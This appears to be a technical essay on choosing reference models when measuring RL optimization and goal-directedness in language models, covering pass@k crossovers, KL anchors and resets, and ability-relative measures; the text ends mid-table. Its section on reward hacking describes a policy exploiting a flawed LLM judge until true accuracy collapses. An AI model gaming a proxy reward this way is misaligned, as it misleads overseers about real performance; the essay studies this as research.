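*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared a model after reinforcement learning with the instruct model it started from. The model was Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that the Allen Institute for AI built from the Llama-3.1-8B base by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning beat the post-DPO instruct model at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. It also lost at pass@256 to checkpoints from partway through the reinforcement learning. The paper estimated these pass rates from 512 answers per problem.

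This resembles the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found in comparisons with pretrained base models, but here the reference had already been through two stages of post-training. Since both models share those stages, the loss at 256 samples must have arisen during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues call the post-DPO model the "base model" in this comparison, so a reader could easily think the result is about the Llama base model.

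The study also measured how many independent directions a model's internal representations use. This number rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2, outputs became less varied during SFT and DPO. The models differ, but it seems that internal variety can grow while output variety shrinks, so anyone who claims that training "narrows" a model should specify which kind of variety they mean.

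The same curves could look quite different with the Llama base as the reference. In the invented example below, the model trained with reinforcement learning solves nine in ten problems 60 percent of the time and never solves the rest. Each of the other models has the same success rate on every problem.

| Model | Success rate on each problem | pass@16 | pass@256 | Samples to match one output of the final model |
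|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 60% or 0% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Post-DPO model | 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | 8 |
| Llama base, if stronger | 1% | 15% | 92% | 78 |
| Llama base, if weaker | 0.5% | 8% | 72% | 155 |

The final model beats the post-DPO model at 16 samples and loses to it at 256, as in the real result. The stronger base overtakes the final model only at 230 samples, and the weaker one only at 460, which a curve ending at 256 would not show. With the weaker base as the reference, a researcher who saw only that curve might conclude that training had not reduced coverage. The exchange rate would be about 20 times as high as when measured from the post-DPO model.

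The real Llama base would probably do poorly at small sample counts. Wang and colleagues found that it mostly failed to give readable answers under their main mathematics prompt, so the comparison should include a prompt with worked examples. The result at large counts is harder to guess. Tülu 3's SFT data came mostly from finished models, so the instruct stages may have taught the model to solve problems that the Llama base almost never solves. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base at every sample count Yue and colleagues tested, and the post-DPO model might do the same.

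If the Llama base overtook the post-DPO model too, some coverage must have been lost before reinforcement learning began, and measuring from the instruct model would miss that loss. If the base stayed below both models, the instruct stages would have added coverage and reinforcement learning would have removed some of it. The published comparison between the post-DPO and final models is consistent with either case.

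## An earlier training checkpoint as the reference

The comparison between Tülu 3.1 and its post-DPO model covered all of its reinforcement learning. Using a checkpoint from partway through the same run as the reference narrows the comparison to later steps. The two models then share a base, an instruct stage, a chat template, training prompts and a reward, along with most of their abilities. After some training, a checkpoint usually also answers in the expected layout, so less of the remaining gain should come from opening words or formatting. The comparison shows how much the later steps changed the outputs or their scores, but it leaves out the effect of all earlier training, including steps that optimized the same reward.

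Developers can save as many checkpoints of a model as they like, but everyone else can use only the ones the developers publish. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 have public checkpoints from the end of each post-training stage, but these can't show when during a stage a change happened. OLMo 2 also has some from within pretraining and mid-training, which Mao and colleagues used for their arithmetic experiments. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints from within Tülu 3.1's reinforcement learning. If a company offers a model only through an interface, outsiders have no weights to compare.

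### How the spacing of checkpoints affects the result

If the checkpoints are close enough together, the summed KL divergence between successive checkpoints will be small for any training run. The divergence between two nearly identical models grows with the square of the difference between them, so halving the spacing cuts each divergence to about a quarter. There are then twice as many intervals, so the sum roughly halves.

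Suppose a run raises the average reward by 4 in equal steps, and rewards at every checkpoint are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Each row of the table divides the same run into a different number of intervals. The rank bits are for an answer whose reward equals the tested model's average.

| Intervals in the run | KL from previous checkpoint (nats) | Sum over all intervals (nats) | Rank bits from previous checkpoint |
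|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 1.05 |

In the last row, the rank bits have fallen almost to 1, the value for a model compared with itself. The sum of the divergences also approaches zero as the intervals shrink, but the gains in average reward add up to 4 however the run is divided. It therefore helps to report these gains alongside the other measures and the number of training steps between the two models. Choosing the interval before looking at the results prevents a researcher from picking one that makes a run look mild or strong.

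### Checkpoint 30 of a model that learns to draw

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to turn captions into SVG code, which describes an image as shapes with coordinates and colours. The reward is zero if the answer is in the wrong format or the code doesn't render. Otherwise it rises with the similarity between the caption and the picture, measured by SigLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common space.

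Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from steps 120 to 900 with the one from step 30. They drew N pictures per caption from each checkpoint and kept the picture with the highest SigLIP score. The later checkpoints did better, but their lead shrank as N grew. The researchers fitted a straight line to each curve to estimate where the lead would disappear, and got values between 10⁶ and 10⁸ samples. They contrast this with the 10² to 10³ samples they cite for Yue and colleagues' crossovers, and conclude that it would take about a million candidates to match what reinforcement learning adds in under 1,000 steps.

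The million is the number of samples at which the earlier checkpoint catches up when both checkpoints draw equally many. Matching a single sample from the later checkpoint can take far fewer. Suppose scores at step 30 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores at a later checkpoint have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. The best of four samples from step 30 then matches one sample from the later checkpoint on average, but if both draw the same number, the later checkpoint stays ahead until each has drawn about 2 million.

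Extrapolating to such large values is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the later standard deviation were 0.78 instead of 0.8, the crossover would come at about 210,000 samples, and at 0.82 at about 41 million, though the exchange rate would be 4 in every case. The crossover also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In the original example, a straight line against the logarithm of N, drawn through the leads at 1 and 64 samples, would put it at about 7,000 samples instead of 2 million. The real crossovers could therefore be even later than the study's estimates, though SigLIP similarity has an upper limit and may not behave like a normal distribution.

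The contrast with Yue and colleagues can't be attributed to the choice of reference alone. Their reference was the model before reinforcement learning, whereas Chen and colleagues used one that had already trained on the same reward for 30 steps. But the tasks also differ. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, so a model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to improve with more samples, while a drawing can nearly always match its caption a little better. Yue and colleagues also observed their crossovers in actual samples. Moreover, a checkpoint reference doesn't always delay the crossover to a million samples. For example, on competition mathematics, the Tülu 3.1 model after 2,400 steps had fallen behind other checkpoints from its own run by the time each had drawn 256 samples. Running the original Qwen model on the same captions, with the same scorer, would show how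 much the reference mattered in the drawing study.

The scorer is another reason for caution because the same SigLIP encoder supplied the training reward and ranked the samples. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on SigLIP's reward tended to use muted colours, while those trained on the reward from CLIP, a similar encoder, tended to use plain red and blue. Part of the later checkpoints' lead may therefore come from learning to produce features that SigLIP scores highly. The drawings also improved on other measures, although the million-sample estimate applies only to SigLIP's scores. A score based on answering questions about the picture rose from 0.325 for the original model to 0.596 after training, and a judge model's score for combining objects correctly rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

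Because the format and reward stayed the same, the study could also describe what the model learned in the later steps. At step 30 the model built a motorcycle from four parts. By step 900 it used eight and placed them accurately, but it still used the same small set of basic shapes. The programs also grew longer, so one sample from a late checkpoint takes more computation than one from step 30. An exchange rate counted in samples doesn't include this difference.

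### Token-level changes during a DAPO run

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's predictions changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. They then took answers written by the final model, checkpoint 200, and examined how each earlier checkpoint predicted every token given the same preceding text.

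They measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two models' predictions from an equal mixture of both. It is zero for identical predictions and never exceeds 1 bit. The paper defines this divergence between the base and the trained model and names no other reference for the checkpoint analysis, so the checkpoints are most likely the tested models here, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the reference.

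The divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest, while most positions hardly changed. The set of strongly changed positions came to resemble the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Some of that late rise is unavoidable, because the final set overlaps completely with itself. The curves are based only on the final model's answers, so they don't cover text that an earlier checkpoint would have written but the final one wouldn't.

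These curves only bound the distance between two checkpoints. They can do so because the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality. If checkpoint 100 is 0.04 nats from the base at some position and the final model is 0.16 nats from it, the two are between 0.04 and 0.36 nats apart there.

Changing only a few tokens can greatly change an answer. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, more than 83 percent of positions had near-zero divergence from the base model. Meng and colleagues had the base model write answers to AIME 2024 problems, with the trained model choosing the token wherever the two diverged strongly. Changing about 280 tokens per answer, or 7.8 percent, raised accuracy from about 8 percent to over 44 percent, roughly matching the trained model. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences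 at its tokens, so if 280 positions contributed 0.5 bits each, the total would be 140 bits.

A small change in weights, like a low median divergence per token, is poor evidence of weak optimization. With the same amount of data and number of steps, reinforcement learning changed the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only about a seventh as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

### Anchors that move during training

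A checkpoint can also serve as the anchor of a KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL*, for example, periodically replaced its anchor with a recent copy of the policy. Researchers call this a reference reset, and the ProRL method (Liu et al., 2025) also uses it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey with later additions, reports that training with a fixed anchor stalls after a few hundred steps.

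The title of the ProRL paper claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's "reasoning boundaries". Whether it does depends on which reference model the finished model is compared with. *Scaling Up RL* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. A problem that the finished model solves and this starting model doesn't would count as an expansion relative to the latter. A comparison with the underlying Qwen base would also include what the small model learned from DeepSeek-R1, while a comparison with the latest anchor would include only the gain from steps since the last reset.

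*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's training procedures, including the one for DeepSeek-R1, among those that periodically reset the reference model. It also covers Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2. Their training objective has no separate KL penalty, but it compares each new policy with the latest one, which has a similar effect. Other methods with a related objective, such as A*-PO and SPO, compare each new policy with the original model throughout training. A reported "KL from the reference" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers say which model is the reference and when they last replaced it.

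### Coverage collapse under a fixed anchor

Huang and colleagues give another reason for resets besides stalled progress. They measure a model's coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, 1/π(optimal response), averaged over prompts. A higher number means worse coverage.

They prove that training can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the base gives an optimal response at least one time in six. They then train with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of responses in proportion to the reward they earn. The probability of the optimal response falls to roughly exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c, before the policy comes within ε of the best possible reward. Recovering takes exponentially many steps. The result holds for any strength of KL penalty towards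 the base, and even with exact gradients, so noisy sampling isn't the cause. On the same problem, best-of-N from the base needs only a few samples.

A smaller invented example shows how this can begin. The best response has reward 1 and probability 20 percent, and a nearly as good one has reward 0.9 and probability 60 percent. The remaining 20 percent is spread over many bad responses with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.74. A gradient step changes each response's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to

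π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

This is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the nearly as good one. The second gains more because the model already produces it more often. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises to about 0.752, but the probability of the best response falls to 19.7 percent.

A penalty for moving away from the base doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a small KL penalty lowered pass@128, although a constructed problem can't show that the same mechanism caused their result.

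If coverage collapses, a checkpoint reference can overstate optimization as well as understate it. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1 in 6 under the base model, 1 in a million under a checkpoint from the middle of the run, and 99 percent under the final model. That response scores 2.6 rank bits against the base model and 19.9 against the checkpoint, so the final model looks far more strongly optimized when the later checkpoint is the reference.

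#### How resets preserve coverage

Resetting the anchor allows a strong penalty without keeping the policy near the base model forever. Each stage trains the policy toward its anchor's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β), and the result becomes the next anchor. With β = 1, one exact stage raises the best response in the small example from 20 to 24.5 percent, because it multiplies that response's probability by the largest factor. Huang and colleagues prove that after t exact stages, the average reward is at most β · ln(C)/t below the best possible, where C is the base model's coverage number.

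The paper also proves a version of this result for stages that are only approximately solved. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target within 0.01 of the best reward, this version requires 249 stages. If each stage lands within about 6 billionths of a nat of its exact solution, which is an extremely strict requirement, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base on at least 80 percent of prompts. The paper's full guarantees for particular training algorithms, including the number of gradient steps, assume a simplified model that adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. The theory gives a plausible reason why resets help, but it doesn't guarantee that a real run with a handful of resets will keep its coverage.

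### Small logged divergences after resets

The next table shows that when developers reset the anchor, the KL divergence in a training log can be a poor measure of the distance from the starting model. The example uses a pass-or-fail reward and a single prompt that the starting model solves once in 1,000 tries. Each stage uses β = 1 and reaches its exact solution, and the anchor resets after every stage.

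| Stages completed | Success rate | KL from the latest anchor (bits) | KL from the starting model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.18 | 4.2 |
| 14 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 9.95 |

The logged value is the same after the first stage and after the fourteenth, though the model has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. For any reward between 0 and 1, an exact stage with β = 1 can't move the policy more than 0.18 bits from its anchor, however far the policy has already moved. The logged values from all 14 stages add up to only 0.72 bits.

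The last measurement is small because the model can barely improve any further on this prompt. A model that can't improve further and one that has barely started training can therefore appear equally close to their most recent reference checkpoints.

### Reward hacking within a run

Huang and colleagues assume the training reward is correct, so their theory doesn't cover reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a proxy reward. If the highest-scoring response is such an exploit, keeping its probability up and moving steadily towards it makes the outcome worse.

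Ackermann and colleagues offer a different explanation of why resets help, which does allow for a faulty reward. They argue that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy, where a slight change to an answer changes its reward a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly between similar answers, such a jump must be an error in the proxy. They find that resets lead training towards flatter regions, where the proxy is more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

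In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model as the judge. The judge had access to the correct answers, but the policy still found ways to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training objective changes with the weights, rose as this reward hacking developed. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm prevented the collapse and gave a better final model.

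A reference checkpoint from just before accuracy collapses can reveal a loss that a comparison with the starting model would hide. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of problems before training, 50 percent at step 200 and 35 percent at the end, while the judge's score rises throughout. The final model beats the starting model on both measures, but it is 15 points less accurate than the step 200 checkpoint despite a higher judge's score. The later steps therefore optimized for the judge's score rather than for correct answers.

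## Which reference shows whether a model maximizes

In the last example, the checkpoint at step 200 showed that 50 percent accuracy was attainable, but only because it happened to do better than the final model. A reference usually does worse than the tested model, and then it doesn't show how much better that model could have done. So neither the base model, the instruct model nor an earlier checkpoint can show by itself whether a model maximizes. The most relevant comparison is between the model and its own ceiling.

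The argument has three premises:

1. A model maximizes a score on a prompt only if no option open to it scores higher than the one it picks.
2. Rank bits, KL divergence and exchange rates depend only on what the tested model and the reference produce, how often they produce it and, except for KL divergence, how it scores.
3. The same outputs, frequencies and scores can occur whether or not a better option was open to the tested model.

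So no value of these measures can show by itself whether a model maximizes. The third premise is the one to test, because the first applies the definition of maximizing to a particular score and the second follows from the formulas. How rare an output is depends on the reference, while whether it is the best depends on the options the tested model had.

### Cases where rare and best come apart

If a task is so easy that the reference always gives the best answer, such as adding two and two, a maximizer gives the same answer. Every reference sample scores at least as well as the maximizer, so the maximizer gets 0 rank bits, and its exchange rate is 1. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a person who is happiest watching television at home. This person gets the best outcome by their own standards every evening, but the commenter hesitates to credit them with much optimization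 power.

A satisficer might have a threshold that only 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) base samples meets. All its answers then score at least 20 bits. If it picks at random among the base model's acceptable answers, it is a quantilizer and averages 21.4 bits. It would score the same even if it could easily write something better. By this measure, the satisficer is far more optimized than the maximizer on the easy task.

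Two models with equal bits can also differ in how much they could improve. Suppose each solves a problem 80 percent of the time and the reference solves it 20 percent of the time. Both average 1.9 rank bits, and both have an exchange rate of 8. One is at its ceiling, because it can't do better than 80 percent with the abilities it has. The other would reach 98 percent if it checked its work, which it can do but doesn't.

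Under uncertainty, an agent that maximizes expected value can score fewer bits than an agent that does worse. Suppose 1 in 1,024 reference samples leads to an outcome worth 100, 1 in 4 leads to an outcome worth at least 90, and the rest lead to outcomes worth nothing. One action guarantees an outcome worth 90, which scores 2 bits. Another has an even chance of an outcome worth 100, which scores 10 bits, or one worth nothing, which scores 0. The second action averages 5 bits, although it is worth only 50 on average. The maximizer would take the first action and score 3 fewer bits than the average for the second.

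Rarity also differs from difficulty. The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the world a person likes most and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press.

### Why very high rank bits don't settle it

Someone who accepts these cases could still think that a very high value should leave little to gain. If only 1 base sample in 2⁴⁰ does as well as the answer, the answer must be near the top of what the base model can produce.

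The answer is near the top of the base model's ranking, but the answers above it can still be much better. Suppose the base model spreads its probability evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, which is one bit of choice per token in a 1,000-token answer. The top 1 in 2⁴⁰ still contains 2⁹⁶⁰ answers, and their scores can differ widely. If scores are normally distributed, an answer at 40 bits is about 7 standard deviations above the base model's average, and one at 80 bits is about 10. A model that writes the 40-bit answer when it could write the 80-bit one is not maximizing.

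An answer at the top of the base model's range may also be ordinary for the tested model. Post-training can teach methods that the base model almost never uses, so an answer that scores 40 bits against the base may score only 1 bit against a recent checkpoint. The reply would then imply that the same answer is close to the best possible if the base is the reference, but typical if the checkpoint is.

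The reply works only when a model's answer scores the maximum possible rank bits, which is minus log₂ of the reference's chance of giving a top-scoring answer. If the reference has 1,024 equally likely answers without ties, the maximum is 10 bits, and a model that reaches it has picked the best of them. But finding the maximum usually requires knowing which answer is best, and anyone who knows that can check directly whether the model gave it. On a pass-or-fail problem, a correct answer is the best available whether the reference finds it half the time or once in a million tries.

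### A reward that any policy maximizes

Another approach is to fit a reward to the model's outputs and then test whether the model maximizes that reward. If the objective includes a KL penalty, every model passes this test.

Take any policy π and any reference that gives nonzero probability to the same outputs, and define the reward as

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)].

For any candidate policy p, the penalized objective then simplifies to

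E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ ref) = −β · KL(p ‖ π), with y drawn from p.

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best candidate is π itself. The proof uses no other fact about π, so it holds for any model, whether carefully trained, untrained or writing random characters.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derived DPO from this result. DPO treats the log-ratio as an implicit reward and fits it to human preferences, and the trained model is the optimal policy for the fitted reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that writing rewards in this form loses no generality. The version in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes an extra term, β · log Z(x). Because this term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, it can't change which answer has the higher reward,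 but it is needed to compare rewards between prompts.

The implicit reward changes with the reference. In the earlier two-answer example, the final model and the base model both give answers A and B equal probability, while the instruct model gives A only 10 percent. Suppose a checkpoint gives A 80 percent. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are as follows.

| Reference | Reward for A | Reward for B |
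|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1.61 | −0.59 |
| Checkpoint | −0.47 | 0.92 |

The final model is exactly optimal in all three rows, even though the rewards favour neither answer in the first row, A in the second and B in the third. So a perfect fit isn't evidence that the model has the fitted goal. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because every policy maximizes a reward that is the same for all outputs. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly said that having a utility function is an uninteresting property because trivial ones fit everything.

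A policy can also be optimal under a penalty without being a maximizer. In an earlier example, exact training with a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the success rate from 1 percent to 6.9 percent. This policy is optimal for the penalized objective but still fails 93 percent of the time.

A reward that fits a model's outputs is informative when it could have failed to fit them. To make failure possible, a researcher can choose the reward before looking at the outputs, or fit a simple reward on some prompts and test whether it predicts the model's choices on others.

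### Goal-directedness measured against random choice

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well they can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it optimizes a given utility function. They consider policies that pick each option with probability proportional to exp(b × utility). At b = 0 the choice is random, and a larger b makes the best option more likely. In tasks with several steps, the formula also accounts for later choices. They find the b that best predicts the agent's choices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the log-probability of those choices under that policy minus their log-probability under random choice, so it is zero for a random policy.

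The paper's simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69 nats because its behaviour is just as predictable, though the paper mentions that one could give such cases a negative sign.

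The measure doesn't require a language model as reference, but it still compares against the uniformly random policy, so it runs into the easy-task problem. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it. They made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and computed an optimal policy for each goal size. The table gives MEG in nats, for the true reward and for a utility function that a small neural network learned from the policy.

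| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies maximize the true reward, but three score about half as much as the first, or slightly less. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well on a reward is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well on it. Scores for the learned utility stay high because each policy heads for the nearest goal squares, which makes it look strongly directed at those squares in particular. With one goal square, the score is lower for the learned utility than for the true reward, although a search over many utility functions should find one that scores at least as high. The search can stop too early, so its result is only a lower bound.

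A small departure from optimal behaviour can also lower the score greatly. A policy that acted at random with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise took the best action, had a MEG of only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for a learned utility. Under the formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but this policy makes both equally often, which is probably why the formula predicts it so poorly.

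For language models, the choice of outcomes matters even more. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. This is close to the implicit-reward result. A useful measurement needs an outcome outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. It also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

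### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replace the question of how surprising a performance is with the question of how much of its ability the model used. They define goal-directedness as

(model's average score − random score) / (ceiling − random score),

where the ceiling is the score the model would get by making full use of its relevant abilities. A value of 1 means that it does as well as it can, even if it does badly in absolute terms, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

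In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers separately had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

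With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. If the simulated ceiling were 16.8 cm and the model's towers averaged 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (These two heights are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on some tasks their results were compatible with full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Longer prompts alone don't explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks within one conversation.

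Two of the cases above occurred in the actual results. In a task that required planning two equal towers and then building them despite random disturbances, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building on its own, yet did no better than the others on the combined task. Because their overall performance was ordinary, only a comparison with their own abilities showed that they could have done better.

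#### How a ceiling changes the comparison

The formula uses a random policy as its zero point, but any reference can replace it. The next table uses different references for a hypothetical model that solves a problem 80 percent of the time. The last two columns use different ceilings and show what share of the possible gain over each reference the model achieves.

| Reference | Its success rate | Exchange rate | Share of gain, ceiling 90% | Share of gain, ceiling 80% |
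|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 16 | 88% | 100% |
| Instruct model | 60% | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Checkpoint | 75% | 2 | 33% | 100% |

The exchange rates are the same whichever ceiling is correct. If the ceiling is 90 percent, the share of the gain varies with the reference, although the model is 10 points below the ceiling in every row. If the ceiling is 80 percent, the share is 100 percent for every reference. Whether the model maximizes therefore depends only on its distance to the ceiling, which one can report without a reference.

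#### When the measured ceiling is too low

The weak point is the estimate of the ceiling, which assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small separate tasks, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. One of their transcripts gives reason to doubt this. Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked only for the height of one block and could measure it as many times as it liked, but it took three measurements and submitted the average. More measurements would have made that average more accurate. The recorded errors therefore include the effect of stopping early, and a score of 1 shows only that a model works as hard on the whole task as on its parts.

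Changing the prompt can show that a ceiling is too low, because a model that scores higher with encouragement wasn't doing its best without it. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built taller towers, mainly when it had five blocks, though they stayed well below the simulated ceiling.

The study is also limited to block-stacking. It left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Their shortfalls are evidence that the method can detect unused ability, but they are weak evidence of how current models behave.

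### Comparing actions with an agent's own beliefs

A model that maximizes can also fall short of the best result if it misjudges its options. If it misreads a map, the route it ranks highest may lead into a wall. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model navigating a grid with optimal policies and also examined its internal activations. The activations encoded a coarse map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. They conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to characterize how an agent pursues a goal.

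Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus the expected value of the move the model made. The gap is zero for an agent that always picks the move it ranks highest.

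Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On situations outside their training data, the classifiers located the agent exactly 34.8 percent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 percent after it, so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate representation of the situation. In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked.

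This is close to a direct measure of maximizing, but the values it relies on are uncertain. In new situations, those values predicted the model's move 29.2 percent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. A gap could mean that the model failed to pick its preferred move or that the researchers misjudged its preferences. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps aren't on the same scale.

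#### Which goal the model is supposed to maximize

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They object that having a goal is easy to confuse with being able to reach it. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering at random. They accept that comparing an agent's performance with its abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with some of these cases.

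Their other objection is harder to avoid. A goal can be described in more or less detail, for example as winning a tennis match or as winning it by a certain margin, and behaviour often fits both descriptions. The satisficer with the threshold of 1 in 2²⁰ doesn't maximize the quality of its answers, but it does maximize a score that is 1 for any answer above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Calling a model a maximizer therefore makes little sense without naming the score. Once a researcher has named one, whether the model could have scored higher is an empirical question.

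### Offering a better option

A model that picks the best available option should switch when given a better one. Testing this doesn't require a reference model, because the test compares the same model's choices with and without the better option.

Suppose a model chooses among five summaries, three of which meet some standard, and a researcher then adds a sixth that the model ranks above the others. A maximizer picks the new one every time. A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable summaries picks it 1 time in 4. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of six equally likely summaries picks it 1 time in 3. Twenty trials are enough to tell the maximizer from the other two, but telling the satisficer from the quantilizer takes many more.

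The test also distinguishes between the two shoppers described at the beginning, who both stop at a good enough price. If someone then offers a lower price that requires no more searching, the shopper who stopped to save time will take it, while the genuine satisficer has no need to.

Psychologists use a related test, instrumental devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed action from habit. They reduce the value of an outcome and check whether the subject still works for it. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, similarly requires a system to adapt its behaviour when its environment starts to work differently. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit behaviour in one setting, but they leave this to later work.

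The block experiments already contain something similar, since another measurement was always available. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers. It had identified the better option and didn't take it. But training may have taught the model to keep its answers short. It could then be maximizing a mixture of accuracy and brevity, like the shopper who saves time, and would count as a non-maximizer only for tower height.

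Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed partway through, to see whether the models would start again. Most of the models that persisted had high goal-directedness scores, but the Gemini models were exceptions. However, a large number of repeated actions may not indicate persistence, because weaker models sometimes get stuck in a loop.

The test with the added option needs several controls. The researcher first has to establish the model's own ranking by asking it to compare the options in pairs, in both orders. The new option should appear in different positions, and in some trials it should be worse than the existing ones, because a model may pick whatever is new or treat the offer as a hint. If a model can tell that the new option is better and still doesn't take it, that is strong evidence it isn't maximizing the score in question. Taking it is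 weaker evidence of maximizing, because a satisficer may also switch, and the model may still overlook better options that nobody offers.

### What each reference is good for

None of this makes the three references useless, because they answer other questions well. The last row gives the ceiling for comparison.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
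| Pretrained base | How much did all later training change the outputs or raise their scores? | Skill from pretraining and mid-training, and how much of the gain comes from format or opening words | To measure post-training as a whole, with a well-prompted base alongside the plain one |
| Instruct model | How much did later training add to a model that already answers requests? | Any reward or preference training the instruct model had, directly or through its data | To study a later stage, if the instruct model's training history is public |
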